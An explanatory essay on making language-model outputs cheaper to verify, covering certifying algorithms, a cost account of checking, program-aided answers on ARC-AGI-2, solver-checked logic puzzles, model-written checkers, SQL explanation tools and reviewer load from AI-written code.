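# Designing AI model outputs that are cheap to verify

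## What it costs to check a model's output

A language model's wrong answers often read just like its right ones, so anyone who wants to rely on an answer has to spend resources deciding whether to accept it. Verification cost is everything that goes into that decision, including the work of confirming that the check tested the right property. One way to reduce it is to ask the model for output that is easier to check, such as a program that runs, a machine-readable proof, claims tied to their sources, or step-by-step reasoning. The idea comes from complexity theory and software engineering and is much older than language models. AI safety researchers adopted it because they want people to be able to supervise systems that do work those people could not do themselves.

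### A product and a typing error

Around 1960, a school mathematics contest gave entrants five minutes to factor the number 8051. Pomerance (1996) recalls in *A Tale of Two Sieves* that he spent the first couple of minutes looking for a shortcut, got worried, started trying divisors one by one, and ran out of time. The shortcut was to write 8051 as 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which factors into 83 × 97. Anyone given those two factors can confirm them by multiplying them by hand in under a minute.

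Suppose a user asks a model whether 8051 is composite, meaning a product of two smaller whole numbers, and the model replies "yes, 83 and 97". The pair of factors is a checkable artefact, which is something a model supplies with or instead of its answer that someone can test. The checker is the person, program or model that accepts or rejects the output, and here it only has to do one multiplication. This check has soundness, meaning it never accepts a wrong output, because any number with two factors greater than 1 is composite, however the model found them. It also has completeness, meaning it accepts every right output if given suitable supporting material, because every composite number has such a pair. Completeness doesn't guarantee that the model will find the pair. If the model replies "yes, 81 and 97", the checker rejects a correct answer because the factors are wrong.

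What the checker tests is a specification, a precise statement of what an output must satisfy: two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8051. Now suppose that the user meant 8501 and swapped two digits. 8501 is prime. The model's answer meets the specification, the check is sound, and the user walks away believing the opposite of the truth about the number they cared about. The difference between what a specification says and what the person wanted is the intent gap, and no amount of care over the multiplication will reveal it. Someone has to look at the number again. A milder version of the gap opens if the user wanted the prime factorisation of 8051, because the product does not show that 83 and 97 are themselves prime. (They are, but that takes another check.)

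### Certifying algorithms

Programmers used this pattern in software long before anyone applied it to language models. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys the practice and counts more than a hundred examples. An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an output y, and the user has to trust it. A certifying program also returns a witness w. A separate checker reads x, y and w, and accepts only if w proves that y is the right output for x.

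Their opening example is a program that tests whether a graph is bipartite. A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and it is bipartite if you can colour each point red or green so that every line joins a red point to a green one. An ordinary program answers yes or no. The certifying version colours a starting point red and works outwards, giving each uncoloured neighbour the opposite colour and recording which point the neighbour got its colour from. Once every point has a colour, the program checks the lines. If the two ends of every line differ in colour, it answers yes and returns the colouring as the witness.

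If a line joins two points of the same colour, the program follows the recorded trails from both points back to the start. Because the points share a colour, the trail lengths are both even or both odd, so their sum is even, and adding the line between the points makes a loop of odd length. Any stretch the trails share is counted twice, so removing it leaves the length odd. The program outputs "no" and returns the loop.

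Either witness is simple to check. For a colouring, the checker looks at each line once. For a loop, it confirms that the lines exist in the graph, that they form a closed loop, and that their number is odd. Such a loop proves that the graph is not bipartite because colours must alternate along it, and after an odd number of steps the starting point would need both colours. The user has to follow only that argument, not the proof that every non-bipartite graph contains an odd loop.

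A checker can be much shorter than the program it checks. In LEDA, a software library that Mehlhorn and Näher began in 1989, the module for finding a largest possible set of edges in a graph that share no endpoints has 280 lines of code, and its checker has 26. A careful person can read all 26 lines, or even prove them correct. In a system built from modules with their own checkers, a rejection also helps locate the step or claim that contains the error, because the faulty module fails its own check before the mistake spreads. But producing a witness can add running time. Certification made testing whether a graph can be drawn on a page without crossing edges take 2 to 10 times as long.

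McConnell and colleagues rule out two bad designs that carry over directly to language models. In the first, the witness is the full record of the computation. A checker can easily confirm that the record is faithful, but it proves the answer right only to someone who already knows that the method is right. A long transcript of a model's reasoning can have the same weakness. The second design has no real witness, so the checker has to solve the problem again to test whether the answer is correct.

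They also describe what amounts to a small intent gap. A checker for a sorting program must confirm both that the output is in order and that it holds the same elements as the input, because a program that threw the list away and returned "1, 2, 3" would pass the first test. The checker must also use its own copy of the input, which the program cannot alter. Writing a checker makes such requirements explicit. Mehlhorn and Näher found hidden assumptions in their own specifications this way, including one that a graph would contain no isolated points.

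Some correct answers have no known short certificate. Consider the question of whether a logical formula over true-or-false variables can be made true by some assignment of values. One such assignment proves a "yes", but nobody knows of a certificate for "no" that stays short for every formula, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. McConnell and colleagues give the general limit. If "short" means that a certificate's length and checking time grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, then only questions in the class NP ∩ coNP, where both "yes" and "no" have short proofs, can have short certificates for every input. Questions outside that class may still have longer or slower certificates. Similarly, one input that crashes a program proves that the program has a bug, but a single run cannot prove that no input crashes it, because that claim covers every input.

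### Is evaluation easier than generation?

Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, disagree about how much of what people want from these systems is easy to check. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike (2022) defends the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. He bases a research strategy on it, in which models do alignment research and people spend their time judging it. His evidence includes formal problems and everyday examples. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play, buyers compare smartphones they could not build, and employers judge staff in much less time than the work takes.

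His best numbers come from NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference where a paper takes perhaps a thousand hours to write and about twelve hours to review, yet separate committees agree on acceptance 77% of the time. This agreement rate can overstate how reliable the reviews are, because committees that reject most papers will often agree by chance, and both can miss the same flaw.

Leike notes some exceptions. For example, writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. He also warns that inputs designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate, and that code too risky to run might be easier to rewrite than to inspect.

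John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the formal part of the argument, that checking is easier than solving within NP, is nearly circular, because NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is a program that halts. Anyone can write one, but no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program halts. He makes the same complaint about the everyday cases. Reviewing a paper, he says, is easier than writing it only because nobody expects the reviewer to catch every problem. People also hand over the tasks they can check, which biases their sense of how common such tasks are. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Jason Wei gives the example of a site like Instagram, which takes a team years to build, though anyone can quickly see whether it works. That quick check does not show whether the site is secure.

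Defenders of the principle have a good reply to the halting example. A customer who wants a program that halts can reject an obscure one and ask for another that halts for obvious reasons, or for a proof. They add that a claimed flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, so a second model can search for flaws and a person can judge what it finds. But confirming and repairing flaws, however many, doesn't show that none are left.

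Wentworth seems to be right that no general rule makes outputs easy to check, and that it depends on the property being checked and the form of the output. But a customer who can choose the form can send back an output that is hard to check, so the dispute becomes about what the customer gives up by doing this. In practice, the customer gives up completeness, since the model will sometimes have a right answer but no acceptable proof of it. The customer also has to know what to ask for, because a property that nobody specified won't be checked.

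Recent findings conflict, partly because the studies measure different things. *The Future of Facts* (2026) observes that researchers use "generation-verification gap" for several different phenomena, from recognising a name one could not recall to preferring prose one could not write. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, in a task on reading genetic sequences, several of the models that almost never produced a valid answer could still tell valid candidates from invalid ones.

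The evidence on code is less encouraging. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that an OpenAI code reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs using a small fraction of the computation that writing the code had taken. The test set held only bugs that people had already found, so it cannot show how well the reviewer catches others. When the reviewer was given less computation, its recall also fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) goes further and argues that the old intuition that checking is easier than generating is reversing for today's coding agents, because complex candidate solutions have become easy to generate and reliable checks are now the harder part.

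The most lopsided figures are for false news. *VEX-Bench* (2026) compared the cost of writing a misinformation article with a model to the cost of checking it with an automated fact-checker. For two of the cheapest models, writing cost about 0.1 US cents and checking cost more than 20. The writing cost covers only producing a plausible article, though, not researching a true one. Web searches made up about two-thirds of the checking cost, and a writer who does not care about the truth can skip them.

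### A cost account

None of this tells a particular team whether a particular form of output is worth asking for. For that the team needs to compare it with an answer-only baseline, the same task done by the same model without the added structure, and to count every cost on both sides. The expected cost per output is

K/N + s + c + p(1 − d)L + (1 − p)fr

with these quantities, all in one unit such as minutes:

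- K is the setup cost, a cost that the team pays once for many outputs, such as writing a checker or a domain-specific language (a small programming language made for one kind of task). N is the number of outputs that share it.
- s is the cost of producing the structure for one output, and c is the time spent checking that output.
- p is the error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong.
- d is the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the checker rejects. L is the loss from an error that gets through.
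- f is the false-alarm rate, the share of right outputs that the checker rejects, and r is the cost of one such rejection.

So p(1 − d)L is the expected loss from missed errors, and (1 − p)fr is the expected loss from false alarms. A perfectly sound check has d = 1. If the check is complete and the model always supplies good supporting material, f = 0. Most real checks, and all human readers, achieve neither. The formula leaves out the work of replacing an output that the checker rightly rejected.

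Changes in the model's accuracy change p. If asking for structure makes the model err more often, p rises, and the losses rise with it even if the check is as good as before.

Other researchers combine the same quantities differently. Trębacz and colleagues score each warning that their reviewer might raise: the chance that it is correct times the cost it saves, minus the human time to verify it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the cost of a false alarm. They chose to miss some bugs to reduce false alarms, reasoning that developers bypass a slow or noisy tool and that people in general check only when checking is easy enough. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, set targets for the false-accept rate (1 − d) and the false-reject rate (f). Their algorithm picks one of several cheap checkers for each response and uses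 an expensive, reliable one only when the cheap checker is unsure. It also sends a few confident cases to the expensive checker at random, because otherwise nobody would learn how many of the accepted responses were wrong. Anyone estimating d faces the same problem.

An invented example shows how the formula works. A reader takes 10 minutes to check a plain-text answer. One answer in ten is wrong, and the reader catches 70% of these. Each missed error wastes 120 minutes. The reader also rejects 5% of right answers, which wastes 10 minutes each time. A structured format would cut checking to 6 minutes and add half a minute to production, but it needs 600 minutes of setup. In the first case, everything else stays the same. In the second, the tidy format also makes readers a little less careful, so they catch only 60% of the errors.

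| Minutes per output | Plain text | Structured, d = 0.7 | Structured, d = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the structure, s | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Checking, c | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Missed errors, p(1 − d)L | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| False alarms, (1 − p)fr | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Total before setup | 14.05 | 10.55 | 11.75 |
| Outputs needed to break even | – | 172 | 261 |

If readers are equally careful, the structure saves 3.5 minutes per output, so the 600 minutes of setup are recovered after 172 outputs. If readers are less careful, it saves only 2.3 minutes per output, and break-even rises to 261. A team with 200 outputs to check would save 100 minutes overall in the first case and lose 140 in the second. Timing the readers would not distinguish the two cases, because both would show 6 minutes.

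If d fell to 0.4, each output in the structured format would take 14.15 minutes before setup, and no number of outputs would make up for the setup time. If readers stayed careful (d = 0.7) but the structured format raised the model's error rate from 10% to 12%, break-even would move from 172 outputs to 216, again more than the 200 the team has.

### Where the cost goes

A shorter checking time therefore settles little until someone has looked for the cost elsewhere. Some moves are worth making. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that the author of a scientific argument pays once to structure it, while every later reader who wants to verify an unstructured one pays to reconstruct it. Moving that work from many readers to one author lowers the total. Other moves only change who pays, or which budget shows it. The places to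 look are these:

- Model computation. A program or a proof takes more text than a bare answer, and often several attempts. This is s, and it lands on the computing bill.
- Lost accuracy. A model may solve fewer tasks when it has to answer in a checkable form. Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of an Explanation*, counted 28 tasks that a model solved only when it could answer directly. For 27 of them, some attempt at writing a program had produced one that fitted every worked example and still failed the test. Training can have a similar effect. Legibility is how easily a less capable checker can judge a solution correctly from its text, and the accuracy that a model loses when its training rewards being easy to check as well as correct is the legibility tax.
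- Setup. Somebody writes the checker, the format or the domain-specific language, and keeps it working when the task changes. If the task changes too often, N never grows large enough.
- Reading the specification. A person who no longer reads the code has to read the statement that the code satisfies, or the intent gap goes unexamined. *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026) ran four models through the same system for writing C programs with formal contracts, which state what each function must do. It found that a model can pass more proofs while also writing more "shell-level" contracts, which capture little of what the task required. The count of passed proofs goes up, and so does the amount of reading.
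- Residual review, the checking that a person must still do after the automatic check has passed. It covers whatever the checker could not test, and it is easy to skip. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk, since a team may come to treat a clean automated review as a guarantee.
- Whoever bears missed errors. The person who saves four minutes of checking is often not the person who loses the 120. If the loss falls on a customer, a patient or the next team along, a format that lowers d can look like a success to everyone who had a say in choosing it.

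## Asking for a program instead of an answer

A shop raises the price of an £80 coat by 15% and later takes 15% off in a sale. A model asked for the final price can reply with a number, or it can write `80 * 1.15 * 0.85` and have an interpreter, the software that runs code, calculate the answer, 78.2. Two prompting methods from late 2022, program-aided language models and program-of-thoughts prompting, introduced this approach, in which the model turns the question into a program and the interpreter does the calculation.

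Running the code gets the arithmetic right, but the code can still describe the sale incorrectly. If the model had written `80 * 1.15 - 80 * 0.15`, which calculates the discount from the original price, the code would have run without an error and returned 80.

A known case can expose the mistake. Suppose the customer has a receipt for a £100 coat that went through the same two changes and sold for £97.75. With 100 as the starting price, the correct program returns 97.75 and the other returns 100. The full procedure works like this: the model writes code, the interpreter runs it on inputs whose right outputs somebody already knows, and the user accepts only a program that reproduces them. Where nobody knows the right outputs, constraints can stand in for them. A school can test a generated timetable for clashes without having a correct timetable to compare it with. (Pseudo-code is no use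 here, because no interpreter can run it.)

One matching receipt is only weak evidence that the program is right, though. A program that takes £2.25 off every price would also reproduce the receipt, but it would wrongly give £77.75 for the £80 coat. A match is stronger evidence when fewer wrong programs would also have matched.

### What the demand cost on ARC-AGI-2

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues measured how much worse a model performs when it has to answer with a program on tasks that do not need one. They used ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, three pairs show every plus-shaped yellow cluster recoloured light blue. A test-taker gets two attempts at each new grid.

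The researchers ran one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, on all 120 puzzles in the public evaluation set. In the answer-only condition, the model produced the output grid directly, twelve times for each test grid, and a majority vote picked the two attempts. In the sampling condition, the model wrote up to 16 programs per puzzle, and an interpreter ran each one on the worked pairs. A third condition added evolutionary search, which makes small changes to programs the model has already written, splices pieces of them together and keeps the variants that reproduce more of the pairs. The search also calls the model again occasionally. A puzzle counted as solved only if every test grid was right in at least two of three runs.

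The model solved 93 puzzles when it answered directly and 68 in the best condition that asked for a program. Programs written in a restricted language, which the researchers had built for the puzzles, solved seven that the direct answers missed, but missed 28 that the direct answers solved. When the researchers also counted programs in ordinary Python, these figures became nine and 21.

The system found a program that reproduced every worked pair for 106 of the 120 puzzles, but on at least 38 of those 106 the submission still failed on the new grid. Checking programs against the worked pairs raises almost no false alarms, since at most two programs in any batch of 120 puzzles missed a worked pair and still got the test right. But it misses most failures. If 68 puzzles ended in success, 52 ended in failure, and the check flagged only 14 of those, or 27%. Passing the check was also weak evidence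 of a correct answer. At least 36% of the puzzles with a passing program ended in a wrong answer, while the unchecked direct answers were wrong on 23% of all puzzles.

The designers of ARC-AGI-2 chose examples from which people converge on the same rule, but many other programs fit the same examples, and running them doesn't show which one a person would have meant. This is an intent gap. With 16 programs sampled per puzzle, 102 to 106 puzzles had at least one program that fit the examples, 71 or 72 had a correct one, and the ranking solved 61 to 64 of these. So on about thirty puzzles every program that fit the examples was wrong, and on about ten more the ranking failed to select a correct program. The researchers trained a classifier to choose better among the programs from the evolutionary search, but the number of solved puzzles barely changed.

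### Stopping early, and choosing a language

A check that can run during the work can also determine when the system should stop sampling. The rule in this study was to sample programs one at a time and stop once two of them reproduced every worked pair but gave different answers for the test grid, since the puzzle allows two attempts. With a limit of 16 programs, the rule reduced sampling by 38% without changing the score. With evolutionary search, it reduced sampling by 49%. Stopping at the first passing program would have reduced sampling by 73% but solved about ten fewer puzzles, because the first program to fit was often wrong. A system that answers directly can count how often its samples agree, but it has nothing to test them against.

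These savings apply to an expensive method, as the costs per puzzle show. The scores below differ from the 93 and 68 above because they give partial credit on puzzles with several test grids.

| Method | Model calls per puzzle | Score out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct grids, one sample per test grid | 1.4 | 63.8 |
| Two programs in the restricted language | 2 | 49.2 |
| Two programs in free Python | 2 | 54.2 |
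| Two programs in the restricted language, plus search | 2 | 58.4 |
| Up to 16 programs in the restricted language, with the stopping rule | 9.9 | 66.3 |
| Up to 16 calls in the restricted language, with search and the stopping rule | 8.1 | 66.9 |

Even after the 38% saving, sampling programs took about seven times as many model calls as direct answers to reach a similar score. Search is more efficient. It solved 9.2 more puzzles than two sampled programs alone, without another call to the model, and typically took 7 seconds per puzzle (though the mean was 100). However, it cannot replace the model, and it solved nothing without model-written programs to start from.

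The restricted language has 91 functions, for operations such as finding the holes in a shape. The researchers built it in six stages from the 1,000 training puzzles, with help from models. With plain sampling, unrestricted Python scored higher in all 15 comparisons, by between 1.7 and 12.2 puzzles. Under evolutionary search with two programs, the gap shrank to about two puzzles, less than the usual variation between runs, probably because a small set of well-behaved functions is easier to recombine. Unrestricted Python also crashed numerical libraries 4.4 times as often. An interpreter tests both kinds of program the same way, so a team that only wants testable outputs doesn't need a special language. Programs built from 91 known functions might be easier to audit than arbitrary Python, but the study did not test that.

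The paper did not test people, so it did not measure the checking time, c, for either programs or grids. It is also a preprint, and the direct condition averaged 16.7 calls per puzzle, more than any program condition was allowed. The extra calls do not explain the gap, because direct answers were already ahead when they had fewer calls, as the table shows. The main results come from one model. A partial repeat with a newer model from the same family, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found a larger gap. Direct answers solved 110 puzzles at eight samples, against 73 for Python and 67 for the restricted language. The puzzles are also public. If they were in either model's training data, a remembered grid would presumably help more with drawing the answer than with writing a program, and the results would then overstate how many puzzles are lost by asking for a program.

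### Handing the logic to a solver

Unlike the ARC puzzles, many word problems state their rules, so the model can translate each rule into a formula and pass the formulas to a solver, a program that finds values satisfying all of them or shows that none exist. The solver's deductions are sound, so any error would be in the translation.

Raza and Milic-Frayling (2025), in *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers*, use an example from a law-school admissions test. Each technician in a repair shop repairs at least one of three types of machine: radios, televisions and VCRs. Yolanda repairs televisions and VCRs, and Stacy repairs nothing that Yolanda repairs, so Stacy must repair only radios. If the model writes the rule about Stacy with "there exists" instead of "for all", the formula requires only that there is some type of machine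 they do not both repair. Asked whether Stacy could repair televisions, the solver correctly derives "yes" from this wrong formula, because VCRs can be the type they do not share.

The full puzzle has six technicians and asks which of five pairs could repair exactly the same types. The right translation leaves one pair possible, while the faulty one leaves three. Someone would notice that error because a multiple-choice question should have only one right answer, but they would have no such clue that a "yes" about Stacy was wrong.

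Raza and Milic-Frayling's method uses small test cases to check for such slips. For each rule, the model also uses the plain-language wording to write one concrete situation that the rule allows and one that it forbids. The solver checks that the formula is consistent with the allowed situation and contradicts the forbidden one. The rule forbids "Stacy and Yolanda both repair televisions", but the faulty formula permits it, so the check fails. The system can then prompt the model to repair the program, or start again with more randomness in the model's output. If every rule passes and the program passes some checks on its form, the system marks the answer as verified. Otherwise it still gives an answer, but without the mark.

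They tested this with GPT-4 on five sets of logic questions. The last column of the table, computed from the others, shows the share of right answers that did not get the mark.

| Test set (questions) | Right, direct answer | Right, this method | Marked verified | Verified answers that were right | Right answers left unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT, law-school test (230) | 33.3% | 71.3% | 21.7% | 94.0% | 71% |
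| FOLIO (204) | 69.1% | 80.9% | 25.0% | 98.0% | 70% |
| LogicalDeduction (300) | 71.3% | 89.7% | 43.7% | 100% | 51% |
| PrOntoQA (500) | 77.4% | 100% | 66.0% | 100% | 34% |
| ProofWriter (600) | 52.7% | 98.0% | 75.2% | 98.7% | 24% |

Raza and Milic-Frayling traced the few apparent errors among verified answers to wrong answer keys in the test sets. For the law-school questions, they confirmed this against the original exam's answers. With the keys corrected, all of the roughly one thousand verified answers were right. Most came from the easier test sets. About 50 came from the law-school test, and 50 answers with no errors are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%.

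The check caught every error in these tests, but it also left many right answers unmarked, including more than two-thirds of those on the hardest material. These false alarms are tolerable because a person would have had to check those answers anyway. The loss from each alarm, r, is close to zero if the person treats "unmarked" as "not yet checked" and not as "wrong". People can skip the marked answers, which saves about a fifth of the checking on the law-school test and three-quarters on ProofWriter. The method does need extra model calls, since the model has to write the program and two test situations for every rule, sometimes over several rounds.

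The mark was less reliable with a weaker model, GPT-3.5. The system marked no answers on two of the five sets and few on the others, and five marked answers were wrong. In one, the model had merged "nice" and "kind" into a single property, and neither test situation separated them. In another, it had turned "Fiona is quiet" into its opposite in both the program and the test situation, so the two agreed. This is a weakness of having one model write both the program and the tests, because the same misreading can appear in both.

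Asking for a program raised accuracy from 33% to 71% on the law-school test but lowered it on ARC-AGI-2, most likely because the model has to do different things in each. In the logic questions, it copies out rules that the text already states, and the solver takes over the long deduction, where models make mistakes. In the ARC puzzles, the hard part is guessing the rule, and a solver doesn't help with that. The gain was also this large partly because the model dates from 2023. On PrOntoQA, GPT-4 already reached 98.8% by reasoning in ordinary sentences, and newer models make fewer deduction errors on their own. Marking which answers are reliable could stay useful for longer than the gain in accuracy.

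### Letting a model write the checks

Receipts, worked pairs and test situations have to be produced, and for many tasks somebody has to write the checking code by hand. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) try to reduce this setup work by having a model write the checks from labelled examples. Their system starts with model outputs labelled right or wrong and has a model write several small sets of Python functions, each function testing one property. It scores every set by how well its results match the labels, and picks a promising set to improve. In one call, the model diagnoses the wrong outputs that the set accepted and the right ones it rejected, and in a second call it rewrites the functions. After 20 rounds, the system keeps the best set. A penalty on size keeps the sets short enough for a person to read, and the best set never had more than six functions.

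The scores are F1 scores out of 100, which fall when checks accept wrong outputs or reject right ones. On a benchmark of multi-step function calls, Gemini 3.1 Pro's first set of checks scored 55.6 and its final set scored 96.4. On competition mathematics, the score for GPT-5.4's checks rose from 38.8 to 80.1. Results varied a lot with the model writing the checks, and the score for Claude Haiku 4.5's checks on coding problems stayed at 37.8.

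Pezeshkpour and Hruschka developed these checks on answers from GPT-4.1 and then applied them unchanged to answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The score for Gemini 3.1 Pro's checks for following instructions fell only slightly, from 81.5 to 79.5, while the score for GPT-5.4's checks for function calls fell from 85.1 to 49.7. A team that changes its model may therefore have to repeat the setup work.

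Even the good scores don't show how the checks would do on new tasks. The search tuned the checks on the same labelled outputs used for the first set of scores, and the transfer test changed the model that wrote the answers but kept the tasks. The functions are also not fully mechanical, because another model call first extracts the values they need from the output, such as the final answer or the list of steps. A mistake in that extraction carries over into the check.

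Learned checks also need labeled outputs. A benchmark's evaluator provides the labels automatically, but a team without an evaluator has to judge a few hundred outputs by hand. That is the work the team hoped to avoid, although it has to be done only once and not for every output. Learned checks make most sense where labels are already being produced, for instance when staff record corrections. They can also reduce the errors that reach the checker. When GPT-4.1 could call the learned checks on its own drafts, its accuracy rose from 34.7% to 51.7% on instruction-following and from 61.7% to 63.3% on function calls.

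### Readers who do not read code

A program helps a human checker only if the checker can tell what it does. Researchers have studied this most closely with database queries, which people usually write in a language called SQL.

Checking a query takes effort even for people who know SQL. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, gave twenty SQL users the same twelve questions. Ten wrote the queries by hand, while the other ten described what they wanted to a tool built on GPT-4o and checked the SQL it returned. The tool's users were 31% faster per question but got 46% right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own. With groups this small, the accuracy gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and a session in which the tool kept timing out accounts for some of it. The two groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with the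 tool and 4.2 without. Most of the wrong answers showed no obvious error, because the query ran and returned a plausible table. Participants' positive remarks as they worked did not reliably predict a right answer either.

People who cannot read SQL need the query in another form. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents STEPS, a tool that splits a query into its clauses, puts them in the order the database runs them, and translates each one into an English sentence. The translation follows fixed rules, so the sentences describe what the query actually does. A model's own summary could instead describe what the user asked for, which would hide the error. When a user finds a wrong step and rewrites that sentence, the tool changes only the matching part of the query.

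A successor, *SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024), also shows the data after each step and highlights the columns that a sentence mentions. In the paper's example, a user asks about flights in the first quarter of 2022 and finds a step that reads "Keep the records where month is January". She changes the months and adds a step for the missing year without looking at the SQL.

Each study compared its tool with DIY, which has drop-down menus for swapping names and values in the query, and MISP, which asks the user to clarify uncertain parts. Participants had ten minutes to answer eight questions with each tool. The 24 participants in the STEPS study finished 6.7 questions on average with STEPS and got 5.7 right, compared with 3.5 right with DIY and 1.7 with MISP. SQLucid, tested with 30 students, outperformed DIY and MISP by almost the same margins. Half of those students had never used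 SQL, and they averaged 5.4 right answers with SQLucid, close to the experts' 5.9.

Neither study measured error detection directly, but the SQLucid figures allow a rough estimate. All three tools produced a correct first query about half the time. Among finished questions, final accuracy was 85% with SQLucid, 67% with DIY and 56% with MISP. If users rarely broke a correct query, they found and fixed about 70% of the wrong ones with SQLucid, a little over a third with DIY and about a tenth with MISP. Users were also fastest with SQLucid, taking about 1.5 minutes per finished question, compared with 1.9 with DIY and 3.3 with MISP.

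The English steps seem to account for most of the accuracy. In a follow-up with eight people, a version of SQLucid with only these steps reached 82% accuracy on finished questions, compared with 84% for the full tool. The extra features mainly saved time, raising the number of finished questions from 4.9 to 6.4.

Neither study included a group with no explanation, so the results show that editable steps beat two other tools, but not whether they beat an answer alone. The closest comparison is less favourable. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning et al., 2024) studied a step-by-step view, a diagram and a chat for repairing faulty queries. According to Ipeirotis and Zheng's summary, none of the three significantly improved accuracy or time over editing the SQL directly, although participants liked the step-by-step view best and non-experts found it more useful than experts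 did. One participant called the steps redundant because most errors were visible at first glance. Editable steps are probably a nuisance for people who can read the query but worth building for everyone else.

Even with a good explanation, the reader still has to notice the errors. When Tian and colleagues replaced the STEPS user with a script that found and corrected every wrong step, the tool reached about 98% accuracy, compared with 86% with real people. Careful readers can also miss some errors. In a set of 100 SQLucid tasks that one of the researchers did, one failed query searched for citizens whose nationality was "French" in a database that recorded it as "France", and the step describing that query would have looked correct.

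There is less evidence about spreadsheet users, and most of it is about how little they check. *TableTalk* (2025) describes an assistant that builds spreadsheets with the user. In its user study, participants did almost no testing with either the assistant or the comparison tool, and evaluators later found formula errors in spreadsheets made with both. The paper recommends explaining each formula when it appears, and points to an earlier tool, ColDeco, that splits a formula into helper columns so that users can see the intermediate values. It is still unclear whether that helps people find more errors.

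An older experiment suggests that such a display would have to get people to inspect the cells. Bishop and McDaid (2008), in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, recorded every cell that 13 professionals and 34 students selected while looking for errors in a spreadsheet. Those who inspected a larger share of the cells corrected more errors. This is a correlation, and more skilled people may inspect more cells, but a helper column is unlikely to help if nobody clicks on it.

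### When a program is the right form

Asking for a program works best when the question states its rules but takes a lot of working out to answer, such as a tax calculation, a schedule or a logic puzzle. The model has little to guess, the computer does the working out, where models make mistakes, and the person checking has a short text to compare with the question. If that person can't read code, the tool should use fixed rules to generate the explanation from the program.

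When the model has to infer the rule, checking its program depends on having enough known cases. The few worked pairs in ARC-AGI-2 were not enough. In the same paper, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues used the method to write decoders, programs that correct errors in quantum computers, and scored the finalists on 200,000 simulated cases that were not used in the search. A program that had fit the earlier cases by luck would be very unlikely to do well on that many new ones. A machine could also measure the requirement, which was a low failure rate at an acceptable speed and involved no unstated human rule. Readable code had a separate benefit. When the researchers rewrote a published decoder in their restricted language, they came across a setting that the standard software package does not offer its users. This setting reduced the failure rate of a fast version of the decoder from 48% of trials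 to 5%.

Reuse also favours a program, because reading and testing it is a setup cost that every later run shares.

Asking only for the answer is likely to work better for a one-off task that has few known cases, that the model handles well directly, and whose code nobody will read. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest a possible compromise, which they did not try, where the model answers first and then writes a program that explains its answer. This might keep the accuracy of direct answers, but a program written to fit an answer the model has already chosen is weaker evidence for that answer. If the program is itself the product, worked examples are not enough, because users will run it on inputs that no example covers, and somebody has to state what the program should do with those inputs.

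## Checking software against a specification instead of reading the code

When a program is itself the product, a developer usually submits each change as a pull request, and a colleague reads it before it joins the shared code. Models can now write changes faster than colleagues can read them. The alternative is to write a specification of what the code must do and have a machine check the code against it, so that people can skip most of the reading.

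### The load on reviewers

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI tools to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month before the announcement and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold rise. That figure covers the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, and it includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. When the researchers compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that AI use accounted for a 1.46-fold rise. Even this estimate is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using the tools.

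The number of pull requests at the company roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Developers did not revert merged changes more often, but that measure misses defects that nobody has found yet. The company therefore cut the human checking time per change, c, but the effect on the detection rate, d, is unknown. These results come from a single company that paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and He and colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound.

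Stolze and Strässle (2026), in *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, interviewed five practitioners about the same pressure. One of them, a software architect and chief technology officer, estimated that reviewing an AI-written implementation by hand takes three to four times as long as generating it. This is one person's impression, and it doesn't show that AI-written code takes longer to review than human-written code, because the ratio would rise if models wrote faster and review time stayed the same.

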